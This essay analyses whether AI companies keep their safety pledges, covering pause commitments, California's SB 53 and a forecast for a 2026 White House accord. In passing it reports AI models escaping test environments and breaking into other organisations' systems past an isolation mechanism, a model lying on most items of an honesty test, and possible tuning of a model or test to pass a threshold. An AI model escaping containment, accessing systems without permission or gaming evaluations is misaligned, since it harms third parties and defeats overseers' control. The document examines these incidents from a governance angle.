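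The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse these changes. It also concluded that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an "unreliable proxy" for what the companies did about safety.

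Axios pointed out that several reviewers had well-known concerns about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, heads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the others. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and let customers choose their own safety controls.

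Bias among the reviewers could affect the grades, but it matters less for the finding about pause commitments. Anyone can compare Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies and see that the promise to pause is gone. The same comparison for OpenAI shows that its policy still contains the promise, with a new exception. The finding depends most on the reviewers' judgment for Google DeepMind and Meta.

The institute also relied on what companies chose to disclose and assumed that official reports were truthful. Its evidence ended two months before OpenAI announced its pause.

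### Late and disputed reports

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and people used it for about three weeks before Google published a model card with safety information. Google's 2023 promise to publish such reports had no deadline, so the delay did not clearly break it.

In 2026, there was a dispute over which model a report covered. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

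Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that when the group asked Google about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the earlier evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that the company had carried out more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, Google may have done the tests on time and published the results a week late.

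The delay at xAI is easier to judge. Gallagher describes the draft framework xAI published for the Seoul deadline in February 2025 as largely placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, so xAI broke its promise, judged by the original date. It would probably be a success in a count that includes pledges fulfilled late, as the highest count for cage-free eggs does.

xAI's August framework made an unusually precise commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater for models that carry out tasks by themselves. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just within the limit.

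Precise wording made the apparent violation easy to see but did not prevent it. The 49% score alone is not enough to tell whether xAI made the model more honest because of the rule or adjusted the model or the test until the result was acceptable.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The company acknowledged in its safety report that its safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no reliable way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

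The framework mostly supports the critics. Its list of requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity includes safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no exception for models that cannot work alone. But the risk description beside that list mentions long periods of independent work, so OpenAI's reading has some basis. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

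These examples cannot be used to estimate how often companies follow their frameworks, because the Midas Project looks for violations and reports published on time attract little attention. An estimate would require checking every release against every rule that applied to it.

### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models. It could no longer make a strong case that the risk of these models helping someone make a biological weapon was low, and its policy required it to treat such models as if they had crossed the threshold, even though it had not established that any of them had. To comply, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

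This is a good example of a company keeping a conditional promise, because Anthropic had to do work it could have avoided by claiming its tests were inconclusive. But Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", so the case is little evidence of what it would do if complying were very expensive.

On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign government from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all insiders working for a government, as well as other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. That may well be true, but Anthropic met a standard it had just relaxed, and it is unknown whether it would have met the earlier version.

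Anthropic has also kept smaller promises. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for each later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it said it had met two of the goals in its new safety plan. One was to complete an internal report, and the other was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than getting results from them.

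Anthropic has also admitted some failures. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one set of safety tests three days after the deadline in its policy, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for finding out what a model can do. It judged the extra risk minimal. In the same update, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A three-day delay hardly matters for safety, but admitting it makes Anthropic's other reports about itself somewhat more believable. By contrast, most of the companies that missed their 2020 climate targets did not acknowledge it.

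### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The most expensive known case of a company acting on its safety framework began when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026. A few weeks later, it found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, was much better at hacking than OpenAI's earlier models.

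News reports described what followed as a pause in response to a Critical rating. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, and had never before paused any AI development for safety. OpenAI's own statements were more cautious at first.

| Date | What OpenAI said about Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
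| August 7 | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| September | It rated Astra Critical | Released Astra |

OpenAI announced the first of these steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its conclusion about Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider pause. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. A separate run, the largest it had planned, stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. OpenAI gave both the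 break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons.

OpenAI acted earlier than its framework required but did not stop all work on Astra. The framework requires a halt to "further development" when a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. Some training and testing continued under the new security rules. If those rules count as the safeguards that OpenAI had to specify, it complied with the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

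OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the pause, without giving a figure, and many research tasks were still on hold on August 18. It also introduced monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being checked. But the company released Astra about a month after its first announcement, so the delay was not long.

The promise may not have been the main cause. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, so OpenAI had reasons of its own to secure its systems and might have done much the same without a framework. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had "always said" it would act if models' capabilities outpaced work on safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). As with the egg pledges that overlapped with state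 laws, nobody can observe what the company would have done without the promise.

Critics also argued that OpenAI should have stopped earlier. Two weeks before the first announcement, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that a model OpenAI was already using internally seemed to meet the Critical criteria. If Calvin was right, OpenAI broke its pause commitment with that model before keeping it for the next one. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, and outsiders could not repeat its tests.

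On August 18, OpenAI also announced that it would revise its framework to cover training and deployment together, saying that it needed to go beyond its current approach. The revision could make the framework stricter or looser. OpenAI decided to rewrite its pause commitment within two weeks of first having to act on it, so its conduct in August may not be a good guide to what the next version will require. Anthropic said that month that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

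### How SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks

Until recently, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. Since the start of 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce risks, and to follow it. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has comparable rules.

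The law leaves the content of the framework mostly to the company. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Because a company can be punished for ignoring its framework, it has a reason to promise less in it.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. Anthropic says it keeps the two documents separate because laws define catastrophic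 risk in their own ways and it wants its main policy to stay focused.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and continued to use its Preparedness Framework. The company said that the new document explains how its practices fit the California law and the European rules, and that the older one remains the basis for how it handles the most serious risks.

Gallagher concludes that governments need to set minimum standards, because otherwise auditors would only check whether companies had followed weak rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the law's flexibility may be a strength, since the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to choose the right standards. Both could be right, because flexible rules may lead to better safety practices at companies that want them but give outsiders less reason to expect good practices from companies that don't.

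### The missing risk tiers

The first major dispute about the law began in September 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it at least three times. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework that it would assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Higher tiers would require stronger safeguards.

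OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three safety reports gave a risk tier in any area. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance with the law. It said that it publishes its findings in its safety reports, and that the governance framework only explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements.

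That defense is stronger for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, which the Preparedness Framework covers, so OpenAI could argue that it had done equivalent assessments under another name. But the framework has no main category for harmful manipulation or loss of control. The closest is AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks partly because it could make human control harder. The Midas Project emphasized the missing assessment of loss of control because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment that summer.

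OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That could satisfy a promise to assess its models but not a promise to report the results, and a court would have to decide which promise the framework contains.

If OpenAI had made this promise in a voluntary document and then stopped mentioning it, the promise would have lapsed, like the climate targets that disappeared from companies' reports. Under SB 53, doing the same may be illegal. But the penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million, or about 0.0004% of the $730 billion that Gallagher gives as OpenAI's value. Bad publicity or an investigation would probably cost the company more.

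The office of California's attorney general announced an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of OpenAI. Because it concerns the attack, the investigation may not settle the separate dispute about risk tiers.

### A new director within a year

In October 2025, OpenAI made a promise that was much easier to check. It signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general that allowed it to restructure its business. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would continue to control the company, but almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Under the memorandum, the foundation had one year to add a director who was not on the company's board.

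On September 9, 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, because only two of the foundation's eleven directors are now independent of the company's board. It also suggests that OpenAI timed the appointment to improve its image after the Hugging Face attack.

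The same memorandum requires the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee adequate staff and resources. The critics doubt that it has, because a few part-time directors may not be able to oversee a company of OpenAI's size. This dispute can continue indefinitely because "adequate" is open to interpretation, whereas even OpenAI's opponents agree that it kept its promise about the new director, for which the memorandum sets a number and a date.

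The appointment also required little of OpenAI, and the promise was a condition of a deal the company badly wanted. A company could be much less likely to keep a promise to pause training, even one with an equally clear deadline.

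## Whether evidence about buyers applies to AI companies

In a 1985 book on forecasting, J. Scott Armstrong listed six conditions under which stated intentions should help predict behavior. The event must matter to the respondents, and they must have a plan, be able to carry it out, and be unlikely to learn anything that would change it. They must also be the ones who decide, and they must answer truthfully. Armstrong and colleagues used this list when they chose cars and wireless telephone service for their comparison.

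A company's promise to publish a safety report with each new model meets most of these conditions, but a promise to pause development at a danger threshold clearly meets only two.

| Condition | Safety report with each model | Pause at a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The event matters | Partly, as a small part of a launch | Yes |
| The company has a plan | Yes, if it has staff who write the reports | Doubtful |
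| It can carry out the plan | Yes | For weeks, but perhaps not for years |
| News is unlikely to change the plan | Mostly, though embarrassing test results could | No |
| The speaker makes the decision | Mostly | Yes, until the leadership changes |
| The speaker is truthful | Probably, since outsiders can soon check | Outsiders can't tell |

Anthropic's old pause commitment shows why we should doubt that a company has a plan. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the policy's history, Karnofsky (2026) writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. By February 2026, he had been pushing for about a year to move away from binding promises. So when Anthropic published the words "we will pause training" in May 2025, someone working full-time on the policy was probably already arguing against such promises.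 Outsiders could not have known that from the text alone.

Anthropic's leaders also thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing later thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause, potentially for years, or something about as disruptive. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is little evidence that a company could or would pause for years.

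A pause commitment is a plan for responding to bad news, so other news, such as a rival catching up, is especially likely to change it. Leaders can also become more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI models to improve more slowly, partly because progress had been so fast since about the summer. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Both statements may be sincere, but what Anthropic does will depend on what its leaders come to believe.

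People who promise a pause usually have the power to order one, whereas the paper wholesaler's contact people often had little say over suppliers. But those who promise a pause can also withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The people who made a promise may also leave while it is still in force. The two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team left ten months after the company promised the team computing power.

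Armstrong's list is a sensible guide, but counting the conditions a promise meets does not give the probability that it will be kept. Intentions reduced forecasting errors by about as much for wireless service as for cars, although Armstrong and colleagues had expected them to be less useful for wireless service because the purchase mattered less and the market was changing quickly.

### A few companies that watch one another

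A survey of car buyers can cover thousands of households, most of which don't know one another's plans. Only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, according to Duball: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each may release several models a year, which lets forecasters check repeatedly whether it publishes reports, but decisions about pausing are much rarer. Buyers also answer in confidence, whereas companies speak to customers, investors, officials and rivals at once.

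AI companies watch one another, so one company's decision can change what the others do. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and it hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safer. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that labs use such measures to set limits on their models and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

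AI companies can also copy one another in weakening their commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow, because they can save money on safety. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A change in government policy can also affect all AI companies at once, as a recession affects car buyers.

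This makes a small sample even less informative. If the outcomes of any two companies have a correlation of r, then n companies tell a forecaster about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With an invented correlation of 0.2, the 16 original Seoul signatories would be worth four independent companies. The standard error of their 38% success rate would double, from 12 percentage points to 24. Adding more companies would not help much, since even an unlimited number would be worth only five independent ones.

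Dependence between companies' decisions does not change how many of them a forecaster should expect to keep a promise, but it makes extreme results, such as all of them keeping it, more likely. If six companies each have a 50% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six keep it is less than 2% if they decide independently and 50% if they all copy one leader.

### When cheap talk is informative

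Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, is not bound by it, and cannot have it verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when a listener should believe such statements, even from someone who would lie whenever lying benefited them.

In their example, an employer wants to give an able applicant a demanding job and a less able one an easier job. If the applicant would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, she will say she is able even if she isn't, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

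Companies' interests usually overlap only partly with the public's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that vague statements can then be informative where precise ones would not be. Suppose a company knows its chance of keeping a promise, and outsiders consider every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. The company wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the true one, but not much higher, because failing would then be too embarrassing. If outsiders believed exact figures, the company would add 10 points, and if they subtracted 10 to correct for this, it would add 20.

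A company can avoid this problem by choosing between two vague statements. It says "we aim to" if its chance of following through is below 30% and "we will" if it is higher, and outsiders take these to mean 15% and 65% on average. Suppose a company with a 20% chance wants outsiders to believe 30%. "We aim to" leaves their estimate 15 points below that and "we will" puts it 35 points above, so the company says "we aim to". If it wanted outsiders to overestimate its chance by 25 points or more, they would learn nothing from the wording.

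When a speaker states their own plans, being believed can change what they want to do. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry out the plan, and self-signaling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true.

Farrell and Rabin use two hunters to illustrate the difference between self-committing and self-signaling promises. If both hunt stag, each gets a payoff of 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to join in does best by keeping it. It is not self-signaling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag. Hunting stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who is at least 87.5% sure that the other will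 do the same. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk is useless here, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal.

Pausing AI development is like a stag hunt if every company would prefer a joint pause to a race. AI Lab Watch recommends that labs in this situation promise to act if they are assured that all the others will. But if each company would rather keep going no matter what the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is not even self-committing. Karnofsky thinks the real situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma either, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

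A company's promise is better evidence of what it will do when breaking that promise would hurt the company. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses the term "tying hands" for making a public commitment that would be damaging to abandon. It distinguishes this from spending money up front, for example on facilities for testing models. A company that has already paid for the staff and equipment to test its models gives better evidence that it will publish results than one that has only promised to publish them.

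### Do statements add anything to a company's record?

Some skeptics would ignore what companies say and look only at their incentives and past conduct. Almost any company has a reason to make a promise, because it is praised before it has to keep it, and when companies sign the same commitment, their signatures don't help tell them apart. Even an alarming statement can serve the company that makes it. Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and skeptics suspected a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Among the paper wholesaler's customers, past behavior also predicted what they did far better than stated intentions.

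However, a statement can be true even if the company had a motive for making it, and companies do not all say the same things. Some attach conditions to their promises or take them back. Anthropic lost some people's trust when it wrote that it could not commit to pausing alone, so it had little reason to write this unless it meant it. The statement should have lowered anyone's forecast that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's record was little help in making that forecast, because there is no clear evidence that it had ever faced a situation that required a pause. The statement mattered less to GovAI's analysts, who already thought a pause was unlikely.

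### Can outsiders correct the bias?

A more optimistic view is that stated intentions are biased but still useful once corrected. Forecasters can correct the answers of car buyers or Australian businesses if they know how far earlier answers were from what happened. Armstrong and colleagues found that such corrections improved their forecasts. They suggest giving intentions more weight when large changes are likely and people have good information about what they will do. AI companies seem to meet both conditions, since their field changes quickly and they know about models that outsiders have never seen.

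The main difficulty is that the bias may change. A household does not know how a statistician will adjust its answer, so it has no reason to change the answer to compensate, but a company can learn that its critics discount "we will" and choose stronger wording. Correcting for the bias also requires data on past outcomes. Forecasters can collect this data for safety reports, because companies release models often and publication is easy to check. There is hardly any for pauses, so a precise correction would be guesswork.

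### Do public promises change what companies do?

Promises may matter most because other people can hold the company to them. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something close to its safety policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He thinks most of the policy's effect came from staff knowing that the goal was public and had the leadership's support, so anything that endangered it met resistance. He expects that embarrassment and poor performance reviews can be a strong incentive even without the threat of a pause. Anthropic also published a report on these safeguards, and when staff considered weakening them, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain why in the next update.

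This is useful evidence about how a promise can work, but it comes from someone who helped design the policy, and there is no similar company without such a policy to compare against. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and worries that the focus on protecting model weights distracted from more ordinary security. So a promise can improve what it covers while drawing effort away from something more important.

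Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Publishing a good safety report meets that standard, but pausing for several years does not. He does not expect a policy with such a goal to make any leading company pause alone for long. Many of the companies' employees also seem to want more than promises. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

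### Do scorecards change behavior?

If asking people about their plans can change what they do, asking AI companies about safety might change what the companies do. A company could notice, when asked, that it has no policy on something. A public scorecard adds the prospect of embarrassment, which the experiments on survey questions did not test.

The evidence so far is mostly about disclosure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index was the first in which five companies answered its survey. That was five of eight companies, compared with five of nine in the summer of 2026. Cumming also reports small improvements in areas such as risk assessment, but scores for current harms fell considerably, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. This evidence doesn't show what the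 companies would have done without an index.

A rising score can also reflect either more safety work or more disclosure. Suppose companies carry out half of the recommended safety measures and publish evidence of half of those, so they score 25%. If the score later rises to 50%, they may have doubled their safety work, or they may only have published evidence of all the work they were already doing.

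Better disclosure can still lead to better conduct. Karnofsky found that writing the report on Anthropic's safeguards helped the company see where those safeguards were weakest. But to tell whether conduct has improved, researchers need evidence that does not depend on what companies choose to publish. They could repeatedly test whether public models resist the same kinds of jailbreak, or have auditors use dated internal records to check whether a measure began before or after a scorecard's researchers asked about it.

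An experiment would be more convincing. There are too few companies to assign some to a scorecard and leave others out, but researchers could assign individual questions. Nine companies and the index's 37 indicators make 333 combinations, which they could divide at random into three groups of 111:

- The researchers don't ask the company about the measure.
- They ask but keep the answer private.
- They ask and publish a score.

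Auditors would later check all 333. If asking changes conduct, companies should adopt more of the measures in the second group than in the first. If publicity adds to the effect, they should adopt still more in the third. If companies improve only their disclosure, they will publish more evidence, but the auditors will find no difference in what they do. The 333 results would not be independent, and a question about one measure might lead a company to improve others. The companies would also have to give the auditors access.

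## Forecasting the White House commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of six AI companies signed a two-page safety agreement, one page of which holds the signatures. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" refers broadly to AI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Duball and Londono, 2026) calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI.

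### The four points

The accord describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the closest account of them:

- Internal controls: monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
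- An internal team: check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator: assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors: receive reports from the internal teams and both kinds of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but the companies committed to them regardless.

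Reports differ on how firm the accord's language is. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the accord "urges" developers to adopt its recommendations, while Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies "committed" to the four layers. As these accounts describe them, none of the four points sets a deadline or requires companies to publish anything. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

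The first point is harder to keep than it looks, because it commits companies to a result as well as a procedure. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. If the promise is read literally, a single new case would break it, and a company that looks for such cases and reports them would appear less compliant than one that doesn't look.

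Much of the rest describes what the companies already do. Deutscher reports that the six had already adopted several of the practices, and that leading labs' internal controls sometimes fail. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An outside check on whether such controls work would probably add more than another promise to have them, so the worked forecast below is about the third point.

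### What has happened since the signing

Trump said that he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days after the signing, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A government body could make compliance much easier to confirm by collecting and publishing the auditors' findings, but if it kept them confidential, outsiders would know little more than before.

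OpenAI and Anthropic have since published the data described earlier on their models' capabilities. They voluntarily disclosed this information about how fast AI is improving, and none of the four points required them to do so.

By December 5, 2026, the accord was less than ten weeks old. A company that hired an auditor in October could easily still be waiting for the report, so the lack of a published audit is hardly evidence against any company.

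### Two questions that someone could settle

Since the accord has no deadline, a forecaster has to choose one. The first anniversary, September 29, 2027, gives a company time to hire an auditor and finish at least one assessment.

| | Outside audit | Board committee |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the company show that an independent outsider has assessed whether its controls on frontier models work? | Will the company show that an independent board committee oversees those controls? |
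| Deadline | September 29, 2027 | September 29, 2027 |
| Sources | Company safety reports, the auditor's report, filings for investors | Committee charters, company websites, filings for investors |
| Yes | A document names the auditor, identifies the controls it examined and gives its conclusion, for work finished after the signing | No committee member works for the company, and the charter gives the committee reports from internal teams and outside auditors |
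| No | The outsider only measured what a model can do, or belongs to the same corporate group | The committee only advises managers, or its charter does not cover safety controls |

Both questions are about disclosed compliance. A company that commissions a secret audit would seem to comply with the accord as worded, but would count as a "no" here.

The rule for the second question also has to specify which board counts. Rugaber and colleagues note that xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the relevant board may be SpaceX's. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. OpenAI may therefore be close to a "yes" already if a parent organization's board counts, but it may have to set up a new committee if only the company's own board does. This choice would affect the forecast more than any evidence about OpenAI's character.

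Nvidia is mainly a chip company and could argue that it has no frontier model for an auditor to examine. The fairest approach is to leave it out of the audit question unless it releases one. Giving it an automatic "yes" would repeat the problem with the 2023 watermarking scores.

People can disagree about how to apply even careful rules. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their yes-or-no indicators. It would be sensible for two people to answer each question separately and for a third, named in advance, to settle disagreements.

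### Choosing a starting point

If a hypothetical signatory had kept seven of its nine earlier promises, how much that record helped forecast the audit would depend partly on the choice of reference class. There are several to choose from among the earlier AI commitments.

| Starting point | Base rate | Forecast after 7 of 9 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 promises, everything under one heading | 13% | 44% |
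| Seoul commitments, fully met by the deadline | 38% | 57% |
| 2023 promises, individual steps | 50% | 63% |
| 2023 promises, members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% | 76% |

The 50% figure for individual steps is a reasonable starting point, because an outside audit is one step, although it has several parts. Four of the six signatories were members of the Forum when Wang and colleagues scored them, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But an audit is more demanding than much of what the companies got points for in 2023, such as joining a consortium. Nobody has the data to work out exactly how much to adjust the estimate for either factor.

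The last column uses the shrinkage formula from Morrison's model. With α and β both set to 5, the forecaster treats the base rate as if it came from ten earlier promises, half of them kept. This is called a Beta(5,5) prior. Adding seven kept promises out of nine gives

(5 + 7) / (10 + 9) = 12/19 = 63%

The forecast would be 78% based on the company's record alone and 50% based on the base rate alone. The combined forecast is slightly closer to the base rate because the company's record covers nine promises, while the prior is equivalent to ten. Prior values of 2 and 2 would give a forecast of 69%, and values of 20 and 20 would give 55%.

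These estimates are all uncertain, and nine cases are too few to justify a figure as precise as 63.2%. Under the Beta(5,5) prior, there is a 95% chance that the company's underlying reliability is between 41% and 83%.

### Three things that have to happen

A company's overall record doesn't show where a promise is likely to fail. For the audit to produce a "yes", the commitment has to survive without revision, the company has to carry it out, and it has to publish evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 0.85, 0.7 and 0.8. Each applies only if the previous stage succeeded. Then

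compliance = 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, or about 60%

disclosed compliance = 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.476, or about 48%

These inputs are guesses, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Change | Compliance | Disclosed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Survives: 0.6 | 42% | 34% |
| Survives: 0.95 | 67% | 53% |
| Carried out: 0.5 | 43% | 34% |
| Carried out: 0.9 | 77% | 61% |
| Disclosed: 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
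| Disclosed: 0.95 | 60% | 57% |
| All three low | 30% | 15% |
| All three high | 86% | 81% |

The last two rows are so far apart that the product is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for producing a number. A forecaster with a day to spend on this question should probably spend it on disclosure, finding out whether the company's earlier outside reviews ended in published reports.

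The 0.85 estimate for survival is higher than Anthropic's many revisions of its own policy would suggest, because the accord is a joint document signed by the president and no company can edit it alone. It is more likely to lapse, with companies no longer mentioning it, or to be replaced by a new agreement or a law. A lapse lowers the second number in this calculation, since companies would not be doing the work even though the text was unchanged.

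The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a company drops the promise but hires an auditor anyway, perhaps because its customers want one. That would still count as compliance with the original text. If the chance of this after a revision is 20%, it adds 0.15 × 0.2, or 3 percentage points, to the 60%.

### How evidence gets counted twice

The 63% from the record and the 60% from the stages are alternative estimates of the same probability. Multiplying them would give 38%, which is far too low.

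Which figure the 63% should replace depends on how the forecaster counted the nine promises:

- If a promise that the company revised counts as not kept, the 63% already allows for revision. It is comparable to the 60%.
- If the count leaves out revised promises, it covers only those that survived. It should replace the 0.7, which makes compliance 54% and disclosed compliance 43%.
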